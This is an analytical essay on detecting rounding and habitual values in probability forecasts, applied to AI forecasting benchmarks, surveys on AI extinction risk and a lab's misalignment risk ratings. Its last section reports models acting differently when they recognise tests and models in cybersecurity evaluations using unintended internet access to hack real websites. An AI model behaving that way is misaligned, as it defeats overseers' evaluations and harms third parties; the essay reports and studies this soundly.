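The simplest experiment is to ask the forecaster to round less. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, 2025) compared 37 additions or changes to a basic forecasting prompt, including one meant to counter a bias towards round numbers. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 questions about events after their training ended.

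The round-number prompt made the Brier score worse by 0.011. The p-value is about 0.04 before correcting for the number of prompts tested. The published table gives a corrected value of 0.774, but the correction seems to have been applied twice. Applying it once gives about 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance under either corrected value. A simpler analysis put the change at 0.007, which was also not significant.

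The study could not have detected a benefit from removing ordinary rounding. Rounding to fives worsens the score by about 0.0002, while the estimated change has a standard error of about 0.005, so the study could have missed even an improvement of 0.01. If the loss of 0.011 is real, it is far too large to come from using finer digits, so the prompt must have changed some forecasts more substantially. The forecasts' average distance from 50 percent rose slightly, from 13.4 points under the basic prompt to 14.1.

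### Heaped answers can still rank questions

Defenders of verbalized confidence can reply that a few distinct values may be enough. In Dai and Wang's experiment, AUROC on the scale from 0 to 100 was between 0.74 and 0.88, and GPT-5.2 had the highest AUROC despite using only 21 distinct values. Its confidence could work quite well for choosing which answers to check first, even though answers given a confidence of 95 weren't correct 95 percent of the time.

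The reply is less persuasive when a user needs a particular level of accuracy. On the film reviews, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that after discarding the least confident 23.6 percent of the model's answers, the rest were 97.9 percent accurate. To reach 98 percent, a user had to discard the entire next heap, for a total of 39.7 percent. With the finer calculated confidences, discarding 28.1 percent was enough.

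Heaps can also make a ranking look better than it is. Some researchers draw straight lines between the few available thresholds, which assumes that a user could set a threshold partway through a heap. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods of estimating confidence. The method that counts how often four repeated answers agree ranked first with straight lines and last without them.

A low calibration error also doesn't show that the probabilities are informative. Ghosh and colleagues converted the models' labels into calibrated probabilities and compared them with how often ten repeated answers agreed on the same 842 questions. The converted labels had the smaller calibration error because they stayed near the base rate of 28 percent. Agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

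### Choosing the right experiment

A researcher can test for a grid by changing the scale. Suppose the forecaster in the example record answers on a scale from 0 to 48, where a belief of 75 percent becomes 36. If the forecaster rounds whatever number they write to a multiple of five, they will answer 35, and their other answers will also collect at multiples of five. An answer of 36 is harder to interpret, because it may come from a habit of thinking "three in four" or from rounding to 75 percent before converting.

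To test for a habitual value, the researcher should change the evidence. If a forecaster's real belief is 75 percent, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise it to 90 percent, and equally strong evidence in the other direction should lower it to 50 percent. The table shows what different forecasters would then say.

| Evidence | Rounds to fives | Says 75 out of habit | Never goes above 80 |
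|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favourable (belief rises to 90) | 90 | 75 | 80 |
| Strongly unfavourable (belief falls to 50) | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Slightly favourable (belief rises to 77) | 75 | 75 | 77 |

A forecaster with a comfort zone moves freely towards the middle but stops short of the extremes. To detect this, the researcher needs evidence strong enough to justify a number outside the suspected range. Weak evidence won't reveal a rounding habit either. Someone who rounds to fives will stay at 75 until the likelihood ratio passes about 1.15, and someone who rounds to quarters will stay there until favourable evidence passes about 2.3.

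This experiment needs far fewer questions than a test based on outcomes. Strong evidence in opposite directions should separate two groups of answers by 40 points. Even if the answers within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, that gap would be about three standard errors with only five questions per group.

The forecaster must believe the evidence, however. Someone who thinks the researcher invented a news report has good reason to stay at 75. To check, the researcher can ask how likely the report would be if the event were going to happen and how likely if it weren't. The ratio of the two answers is the forecaster's own likelihood ratio, which the researcher can use to calculate how far the number should have moved.

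## Applying the tests to AI forecasting systems

By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people. Some of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that asks AI systems 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and templates generate the rest from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions that the systems and the superforecasters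 answered.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest called FutureEval, in which AI systems (bots) answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points. On yes/no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 therefore corresponds to probabilities of about 75.2 and 75 percent, and a gap of 20 to about 75 and 61 percent. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

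The leading bots are specialised systems that search for news and combine several forecasts. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them.

These results don't show whether the systems' numbers cluster, because forecasts can cluster with very little loss of accuracy. Rounding a calibrated forecast between 50 and 75 percent to the nearest five lowers its score on Metaculus's scale by about 0.05 points on average. Wilson's p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, roughly sixty times that loss.

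Even severe clustering could change a system's Brier score too little to be detected. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions from the forecasting company FutureSearch, and reports that it can detect Brier score differences of 0.004. A system that rounded evenly spread, calibrated beliefs to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent would raise its Brier score by only 0.0033.

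A well-calibrated agent can still forecast poorly. Liptay and colleagues compared four AI agents, and the one built on Grok 4.20 had the smallest calibration error (0.003) but the worst Brier score (0.165), because its forecasts had little resolution. Checking whether an agent's forecasts are consistent with one another has the same weakness. FutureSearch points out that an agent that answered 50 percent to every question would be perfectly consistent but useless.

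### Published forecasts and open data

Published calibration charts are usually too coarse to show clustering at habitual values. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) groups forecasts into ten equal bins, as FutureSearch does on its leaderboard. Forecasts of 70, 72, 75 and 79 percent all go into the same bin.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Claude Sonnet put only three of its forecasts between 50 and 60 percent. The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three were right and nearly certain. Excluding those questions leaves 414 Claude Sonnet forecasts, still with only three in that range. This could reflect a habit of avoiding the middle, like the one in The Weather Channel's forecasts, but it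 may also be that few of the outcomes looked close to even.

Some heaps in ForecastBench come from market prices. The benchmark's tournament version shows each system a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price it was shown on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Rounding evenly spread prices to the nearest five points would move them by a median of 1.25 points. GPT-4.5 therefore seems to have used finer values than multiples of five when it had a price to copy, although many prices may have been so close to 0 or 100 that rounding would hardly have moved them.

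*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 resolved ForecastBench forecasts on market questions and found that half of the questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100. A cluster of a system's forecasts near 0 or 100 may therefore be a correct response to easy questions.

Several records are open to anyone who wants to run the tests.

| Record | Information available to the model | Main limitation for these tests |
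|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, tournament version | A market price, and often web search | Many systems publish only a processed number and may copy the price |
| ForecastBench's own models without a price | The question and background | The models have no news, so they may give the same number out of ignorance |
| FABench, from Wang and colleagues | News and web pages from before the forecast date, with market sites blocked | 287 questions, of which 54 have a market price |
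| BTF-2, from FutureSearch | Web pages saved before the outcome | The published forecast combines several steps |

The BTF-2 data contain a probability from 0 to 100 for each question, so anyone can plot a histogram of the forecasts. FutureSearch reports that the forecasts average 29.2 percent, that 27.3 percent of the events happened, and that many questions fall between 20 and 40 percent. That concentration is unsurprising, since about a quarter of the events happened. These forecasts come from the company's best system, so they cannot show how a single model rounds.

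### An audit of bad forecasts

FutureSearch has also published examples of an agent that seemed to retreat from its own conclusion. Liptay and colleagues gave human forecasting experts 130 of the worst BTF-2 forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. The experts judged most of them high quality but found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. To exclude one-off mistakes, the researchers ran the agent again and kept only errors it repeated. In one type of error, the agent produced a good forecast and then fell back on a more conservative one.

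FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes the clearest case. The question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, and more than two million did. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general election turnout had historically been 1.22 times as high, which implied 1.34 million voters. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25 percent.

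The calculation did not justify near-certainty, because 1.34 million is only 3 percent above the threshold. If the ratio typically varies by 0.2 from one election to the next, the calculation supports a probability of about 57 percent. The agent's answer was 32 points lower. Rounding to fives or tens can't explain that gap, and rounding to the nearest 25 would have given 50.

The other examples are weaker. The agent gave an 8 percent chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, after describing the route the council later took. It gave a 10 percent chance of direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments, which also happened. But describing how an event could happen is different from concluding that it will. In a fourth case, the agent gave an 85 percent chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8 percent, and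 it fell by about 5 percent. If anything, that forecast was too confident. The four probabilities run from 8 to 85 percent, so they don't suggest that the agent keeps to a narrow range.

FutureSearch suggests that training a model not to be overconfident may have caused the retreats. It also compares them to the forecasters' adage that "things don't happen". The examples can't show whether either idea is right, because the researchers chose the forecasts for their bad scores.

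Suppose an agent describes how an event could happen but then falls back to 25 percent, and does this on 100 questions where 25 percent is the correct probability. About 25 of the events will happen, and the forecast for each will get a Brier score of 0.5625. The other 75 or so forecasts will score 0.0625. A reader who looks only at the worst scores will see the cases in which the agent fell back to 25 percent and the event happened, but none of those in which falling back improved its score.

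Liptay and colleagues tried to reduce hindsight bias by selecting about half of the sample based on the gap between the agent's score and that of a better system. This helps exclude events that surprised everyone, but the outcome still affects which questions qualify. If the agent says 25 percent and the better system says 40, the agent gets the worse score if the event happens and the better score if it doesn't, so the question can qualify only if the event happens.

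The audit shows that an agent can write down a calculation and then state a number well below what the calculation supports. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether it makes forecasts worse on average. Wang and colleagues traced failures in their own test to other causes: agents trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, followed a mistaken consensus, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

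### Measuring how often a model retreats

For a fair sample, the analyst would choose forecasts at random, regardless of their scores. Readers who don't know the outcomes would see each explanation with the final number removed and write down the probability that the reasoning supports. The analyst would then compare the readers' numbers with the agent's and count differences in both directions. Having two readers assess each explanation would show how much of the difference comes from disagreement about what the text means. If 10 of 200 explanations contained a clear retreat, the rate would be 5 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 9 percent. The analyst should look at the outcomes only after this count, to check whether the readers' or the agent's numbers were more accurate.

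One of the prompts in *ForecastBench* (2024) instructs the model to list reasons for and against, write an initial probability, and then reconsider before giving its final answer. An analyst can subtract the initial probability from the final one for every question, which would make a systematic movement towards 50 percent or towards "no" easy to see. The initial probability may already reflect a habit, though, and the model may only be correcting a rash first answer, as the prompt is meant to make it do.

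A model's written forecast can also be compared with a probability that a formula calculates from the evidence. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model judge each piece of evidence without seeing the rest, then uses a fixed formula to combine these judgments with a base rate. With the same evidence, this improved most measures of accuracy and calibration over asking the model for a forecast directly. If a model's written forecasts are regularly closer to 50 percent than the calculated ones, the model may be hedging more than the evidence justifies. But the calculated probability depends on how the formula's designers turned phrases such as "strong support" into numbers, and the formula exaggerates the evidence if two apparently separate reports have the same origin.

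### How averaging and recalibration change heaps

Many systems process the model's answers before publishing a forecast, and each step can hide clusters in the model's stated probabilities or move them to other values. Among the ways to improve accuracy, Liptay and colleagues list averaging several runs of the same agent and adjusting forecasts to match past frequencies. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes Cassi AI's leading ForecastBench entry as an ensemble adjusted towards the crowd's forecast.

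The average of five multiples of five can be any whole percentage. For example, 70, 70, 75, 75 and 80 average 74. Suppose a model answers 75 half the time, and 70 and 80 a quarter of the time each, independently on each run. The table shows what a user would see after combining five answers to each question.

| Published value | One answer | Average of five | Median of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25% | 0.1% | 10% |
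| 71 to 73 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 74 | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 79% |
| 76 | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| 77 to 79 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 80 | 25% | 0.1% | 10% |

Averaging answers across runs smooths the grid into a hump, and no test of the published numbers could then detect the grid. Taking the median makes the heap at 75 taller, because the median of an odd number of answers is always one of those answers. A strong habit remains visible with either method. If the model gives 75 on every run, the average is also 75, so a sharp heap in averaged forecasts is better evidence of a favourite number than one in single answers.

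Averaging is still worthwhile for accuracy. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 agent eight times on 200 difficult questions, and its answers to the same question had an average standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Variation of that size adds at least 0.0064 to the expected Brier score, about 30 times as much as rounding to fives adds. Averaging five independent runs would remove four-fifths of that increase.

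Recalibration moves clusters of forecasts to new values without spreading them out. A common method is to multiply each forecast's log-odds by a constant greater than 1, which pushes forecasts away from 50 percent to correct for excessive caution. With a constant of 1.73, log-odds of 1.10 become 1.90, so a cluster at 75 percent moves to 87 percent.

| Original forecast (percent) | 5 | 25 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 95 |
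|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After recalibration (percent) | 1 | 13 | 50 | 67 | 87 | 98 | 99 |

Suppose a model uses the 19 multiples of five from 5 to 95 equally often. After recalibration, only three of the 19 values (5, 50 and 95) are multiples of five. Multiples of five therefore fall from 100 percent to 16 percent of forecasts, slightly below the share for a forecaster who never rounds. Over 200 forecasts, the chi-squared statistic for final digits falls from about 800 to about 27, which is still above the usual limit of 16.9 but too small to suggest that the model rounded every answer.

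A count of distinct values is more reliable here. The record still contains only 19, while 200 random picks from the 99 whole percentages would contain about 86. An analyst who knows the constant, 1.73, can also divide the log-odds by it to recover the original grid, except near 0% and 100%, where rounding to whole percentages loses too much information.

Other adjustments can create or remove heaps. If a developer caps forecasts at 3 and 97 percent, all more extreme forecasts pile up at those two values, even though the model itself didn't produce them unusually often. If the system averages the model's forecast with a market price, a heap at 75 percent spreads out because market prices vary across questions.

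### Repeated runs and similar models

An analyst could collect thousands of answers by running one model many times on the same questions. The extra runs help measure how much its answers vary but, like one person's repeated forecasts, they don't increase the number of questions in the sample.

Using several models helps less than it seems. Spiro calculated each model's error on every question, as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and correlated the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation was 0.77. With $n$ forecasters and an average correlation of $r$, the effective number of independent forecasters is

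$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro calls them "a single oracle with noise".

The figure overstates how similar the models' forecasts are, because their errors are all measured against the same outcomes. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Spiro's data allow a rough estimate of this effect. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, and the models averaged 0.175. If the crowd's forecasts were the best possible and each model deviated from them independently, the models' errors would still have a correlation of about 0.5. The rest of the correlation probably reflects shared mistakes, including some due to missing information, since the crowd could search for news and the models could not.

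Results from FutureEval hint at the same problem. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, while a team of the ten best lost by 0.26. Independent errors would tend to cancel in a larger team, so the larger loss suggests that the bots share errors, but it could also reflect the many weaker bots on that team.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence that the questions caused a cluster, because two language models trained on similar text may both favour 75%. A comparison on the same questions should therefore include human forecasts or market prices as well as other models.

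### A procedure for public data

An analyst who wants to test a current AI system can combine the methods as follows:

1. Save every answer that the model writes, before any averaging, recalibration or cap.
2. Choose the values to test, and the market price at which to split the events, before looking at the results.
3. Take one answer per question, compare each chosen value with its neighbours and count the distinct values.
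4. Compare the model's range and favourite numbers with those of human forecasters and the market, on the same questions and dates.
5. Take all the events to which the model gave the same number, split them by market price, and compare how often the events in each half happened.
6. Resample whole questions, with all their runs and models, to see how much the results could vary by chance.

FABench suits the first three steps. Wang and colleagues have released their code, questions and archive, so an analyst can run a model and keep its raw answers. They also ask each model every question under four conditions, from no research to full research. A model that gives 75 both before and after reading informative news is more likely to be answering from habit than one whose answer changes.

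For the second step, an analyst with no particular value in mind can search for heaps in a random half of the questions and test for them in the other half. Testing more systems also produces more false alarms. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries to see whether they beat the market price. If an analyst tested that many for a heap at 75, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, about 26 would be flagged by chance even if none had a heap there.

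The fifth step is the hardest to do well because it needs many forecasts that state the same probability. FABench's 54 questions with market prices are too few. A model that answered 75 percent on a fifth of them would supply 11 forecasts, and detecting even a 20-point difference takes about 110. ForecastBench's longest records contain about 3,000 resolved market questions, so a probability that a model gave on 2 percent of them would supply 60 forecasts.

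A difference between the two halves can also have more than one cause. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, divide a forecaster's loss into an *information gap* and a *reporting gap*. For the Brier score, let $q$ be the chance of the event given everything public, $h$ the chance given only what the agent found, and $p$ the number it stated. The average avoidable loss is

$$E\big[(q-h)^2\big] + E\big[(h-p)^2\big]$$

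The first term is the information gap, and the second is the reporting gap, which includes rounding, habits and comfort zones. If a model had no access to the market price or the news behind it, splitting its forecasts by price mixes the two gaps.

ForecastBench can help separate habit from missing information because it runs its own models twice on identical questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus found that the price improved accuracy in 29 of 30 runs. Without it, the models scored 51.5 on the benchmark's index, barely above the 50 that always answering 50 percent would earn, so forecasts from those runs are weak evidence about habits. In the runs with a price, the analyst knows that the model saw it. If the model answered 75 both when the price was 60 and when it was 90, and events happened about as often as the prices implied, missing information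 can't explain the repeated answer.

The analyst should split the events by the price in the prompt. Dominus notes that the benchmark scores systems against a price from ten days later, which was not in any system's prompt.

Resampling matters more for AI records than for human ones, because each question can have dozens of forecasts. Ye and colleagues tested their agent on several dates for each event and resampled by event when they calculated their ranges.

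### Which results point to which cause

The table shows what each cause would produce in the raw answers of a model that had seen the market price.

| Check | Rounding | Comfort zone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values used | Only points on a grid, such as multiples of five | Any values, but within a limited range | Heaps, if any, where people and markets also have them |
| Range on shared questions | About as wide as the market's | Narrower than the market's | About as wide as the market's |
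| Events given the same number | Chances differ by no more than the width of the grid | Chances differ widely at the edge of the range | Chances are similar |
| Response to much stronger evidence | Moves to another point on the grid | Stops at the edge | Moves about as far as the evidence justifies |

Suppose a model never gives a probability above 85 percent, and the market price was above 95 for 40 of the events the model put at 85 percent. If 39 of those events happened, the result points to a comfort zone. If each event's true chance were 85 percent, 39 or more would happen only about once in 80 such samples.

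A model with a habitual value in the middle of the scale would show a different pattern from all three columns. It would use the whole range but still give 75 to events with prices of 55 and 95. *FutureSim* (2026) replays dated news to agents while they forecast, so an analyst could check whether an agent still forecasts 75 after a report that should have changed the forecast.

A shortage of extreme forecasts doesn't by itself show that a forecaster has a comfort zone. FutureSearch counted near-certain forecasts on its newer benchmark, BTF-3, to check whether models had learned the outcomes in training. Claude Opus 5 made fewer forecasts with at least 98 percent certainty than most of the other models, but it had the best Brier score of any single model, 0.116 on 2,015 yes/no questions.

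## Applying the tests to AI safety assessments

A company's assessments of how dangerous its own AI models are provide little data for these tests. The company may publish only a few ratings a year, usually in words such as "very low", and it has a commercial interest in the result. Surveys of experts produce many more numbers, but the catastrophes they cover may never happen, or may leave nobody to score the forecasts.

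Even a known outcome would provide little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one expert gives a 5 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century and another gives 0.5 percent. If humanity survives, the evidence favours the second expert by a ratio of only 0.995 to 0.95, or about 1.05. The table shows what we can still learn from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Surveys of experts | A company's ratings | A model's statements about itself |
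|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities alone | Usable with hundreds of answers | Too few | Usable, though repeated runs are not new judgments |
| One assessor's answers across questions | Usable if each person answers enough questions | Limited to a few threats | Usable |
| Outcomes | Only for related short-term questions | Only for lesser incidents | Unavailable for questions such as consciousness |
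| An experiment | Usable | Possible if the company cooperates | Easy to run |

### Expert estimates of catastrophic risk

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using differently worded questions about the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
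| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than a disaster from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high as the median for AI advances in general, while the mean was only a fifth higher. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording of the loss-of-control question may have made the danger more vivid. But the median can exaggerate such differences when answers cluster. If hardly anyone answers 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%, a small shift in the answers can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

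A median that falls on a heap can also hide a change of opinion. If 460 of 1,000 people answer below 5 percent, 120 answer exactly 5 and 420 answer above it, the median is 5. It would still be 5 if 79 people moved from below 5 to above it, but if a few more moved, it would jump to the next value in use, which might be 10. AI Impacts had also found medians of 5 and 10 for the first two questions in 2022, and we can't tell from those medians alone whether opinion had stayed the same. The share of people at or above several levels, such as 1, 5 and 10 percent, would be more informative.

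Many estimates of catastrophic risk are below 5 percent, where an evenly spaced grid works badly. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, someone who believes 0.38 has to answer 0 or 1. (Nobody need have said 0.38, either. With an even number of forecasters, middle answers of 0.25 and 0.5 would give that median after rounding.)

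The difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent is small in percentage points, but it is a tenfold difference in expected deaths. In log-odds it is about 2.3, the same as the difference between 50 and 91 percent. Yet stating 1 percent when the true chance is 0.1 percent adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, less than rounding to the nearest 5 percent adds on average.

A better grid for small risks has steps that multiply, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent. An analyst can then compare 1 percent with 0.5 and 2. If people round to the nearest of these values on a logarithmic scale, an answer of 1 covers beliefs from 0.71 to 1.41, while the three values together cover 0.32 to 3.16. The expected share at 1 is therefore

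$$\frac{\log_{10}(1.41/0.71)}{\log_{10}(3.16/0.32)} \approx 0.30$$

if beliefs are spread evenly on that scale. Among 100 people who answer 0.5, 1 or 2 percent, about 30 should say 1, with a standard deviation of 4.6. A count of 55 would be a clear heap. People who use only powers of ten would also produce one, so the analyst should check whether 0.1 and 10 stand out too.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also changed the scale. When it asked members of the American public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. In another version, where people saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Rounding can't explain this gap. Many people probably had no stable number in mind. The examples may also have lowered the answers, so the second figure is not necessarily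 closer to what people believed.

### Reader forecasts about AI

Forecasts about less drastic events are easier to check. Carlini (2025), a computer scientist, published the answers that readers of his website gave to 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, on subjects including the value of AI companies and the damage from an AI catastrophe. For most questions, readers had to give a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the correct answer.

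One question asked what share of the other participants the best available AI system would have beaten in a programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow, and so far apart, that no possible answer for 2027 lay inside more than half of them. If reader $i$ gives the range from $L_i$ to $U_i$, the largest share of $N$ readers who can be right is

$$\max_x \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[L_i \le x \le U_i]$$

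The bracketed term is 1 if $x$ is inside the range and 0 if it isn't. If the result is 50 percent and everyone has claimed 90 percent, the group is overconfident whatever happens. Few other checks on accuracy can be done without knowing the outcome, and this one would work equally well for ranges in a risk assessment.

The questions about 2027 will soon have outcomes as well. If a reader's ranges were well judged, they should contain the outcome for about 27 of 30 questions, with a standard deviation of 1.6 if the questions were independent. The questions aren't independent, because faster progress than expected would put many outcomes outside their ranges at once. The test also can't detect habit unless the analyst looks at the widths of the ranges. Someone who always gives a range 20 points wide, for both unemployment and programming contests, may have a habitual width.

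The form produced some of the clustering. Carlini capped one question at $3 trillion, and many readers expected the 2030 figure to reach or exceed the cap. On the catastrophe question, nearly every range that included a million deaths or a trillion dollars of damage also included zero, so if no catastrophe happens, those ranges will be as correct as the ranges of readers who saw no danger.

### One laboratory's ratings

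Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, regularly rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on aims its developers would reject. The table lists eight of these ratings, each with a measurement of the same model where a useful one exists. *Evaluation awareness* here is the share of test transcripts in which a model's internal activity suggested that it had recognised the test and that this affected a choice.

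| Date | Model | Rating | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | – |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | – |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Destructive actions 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low | 50.3% on a test of replacing Anthropic's researchers |
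| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low | 62.8% for Model 2 on the same test |
| 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low | Evaluation awareness 35% |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Low | Evaluation awareness 36% |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low | Evaluation awareness 43% |

According to *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview tests, destructive actions fell about thirtyfold. Anthropic still rated that model's risk as higher than its predecessors', partly because it was more capable and worked with less supervision.

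This can be reasonable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August assessment, explains that Anthropic divides each risk into three factors:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{misaligned action}) \times \text{harm if it occurs} \times \text{share of harm not prevented}$$

If the first factor falls thirtyfold and the second rises fortyfold, the risk goes up. A measured rate of misbehaviour covers only the first factor, so it is not enough to determine whether the rating should rise or fall.

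The only category change, in August, followed a different kind of new evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to Mowshowitz, models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic discovered this only later, in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic's detailed argument still supported "very low", but the company chose "low" because it was less sure of the argument.

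The August change is evidence against a purely habitual rating. It also shows how a rating can stay the same without being habitual, since Anthropic's assessors could not respond to incidents they did not know about. Ye and colleagues distinguish this information gap from the reporting gap.

After August, evaluation awareness rose from 35 to 43 percent, but the rating stayed at "low". In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can say how far the rating should have moved. Also, if "low" covers a tenfold range of probabilities, a risk near the bottom could double three times and still be rated "low".

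### How many identical ratings would be suspicious

Suppose an assessor who responds properly to evidence would change category one time in five. Twelve ratings contain eleven opportunities to change, so the chance that all twelve are identical is

$$0.8^{11} \approx 0.086$$

or about 9 percent. A run of twelve identical ratings is therefore weak evidence that the assessor is stuck. The chance falls below 5 percent only at fifteen ratings, which would take nearly four years at four a year.

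Anthropic's eight ratings gave it seven opportunities to change category, and it did so once. An assessor with a one in five chance of changing category each time would average 1.4 changes, and would make one or none 58 percent of the time. The series looks like a responsive assessor's, but a fairly stubborn assessor could easily have produced it too.

Eight also overstates the number of independent ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the risk "remains" low, as set out in the August report, so the later ratings partly repeat one judgment. Clerical errors also matter in such a short record. Anthropic first described the risk from Mythos 5 as "low" in the summary of its system card, then corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. An analyst who had saved the first version would wrongly count a change in June.

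Comparing ratings across threats gives a little more evidence of habitual wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rates the risks from sabotage by AI models and from the production of known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rates automated research as "very low" and novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Four threats are too few to show habitual use of one phrase.

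A second assessor would help if it were independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the rating for Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. But METR had started from Anthropic's argument and wording, so its agreement on the phrase is weaker evidence than a separately formed rating would be.

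The terms of a review matter as well. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's own report and that the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But one published review can't show whether reviewers write more cautiously when they know the company has a veto.

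### Estimates just below a threshold

Some safety policies attach obligations to a particular level of risk or capability. This gives a company a reason to report an estimate just below that level, as a researcher has a reason to report a p-value just below 0.05. Anthropic's policy sets such a level for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the level is reached when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

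In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its work "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

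The evidence can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's later estimate as roughly twofold, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is

$$\sqrt{1.3 \times 3} \approx 1.97$$

If the uncertainty is symmetrical on that scale, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is about 48 percent. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

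Part of the disagreement may be about the definition. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic looked for a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR thought that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.6. That would meet a twofold threshold for total acceleration, but not one that counts only AI's contribution.

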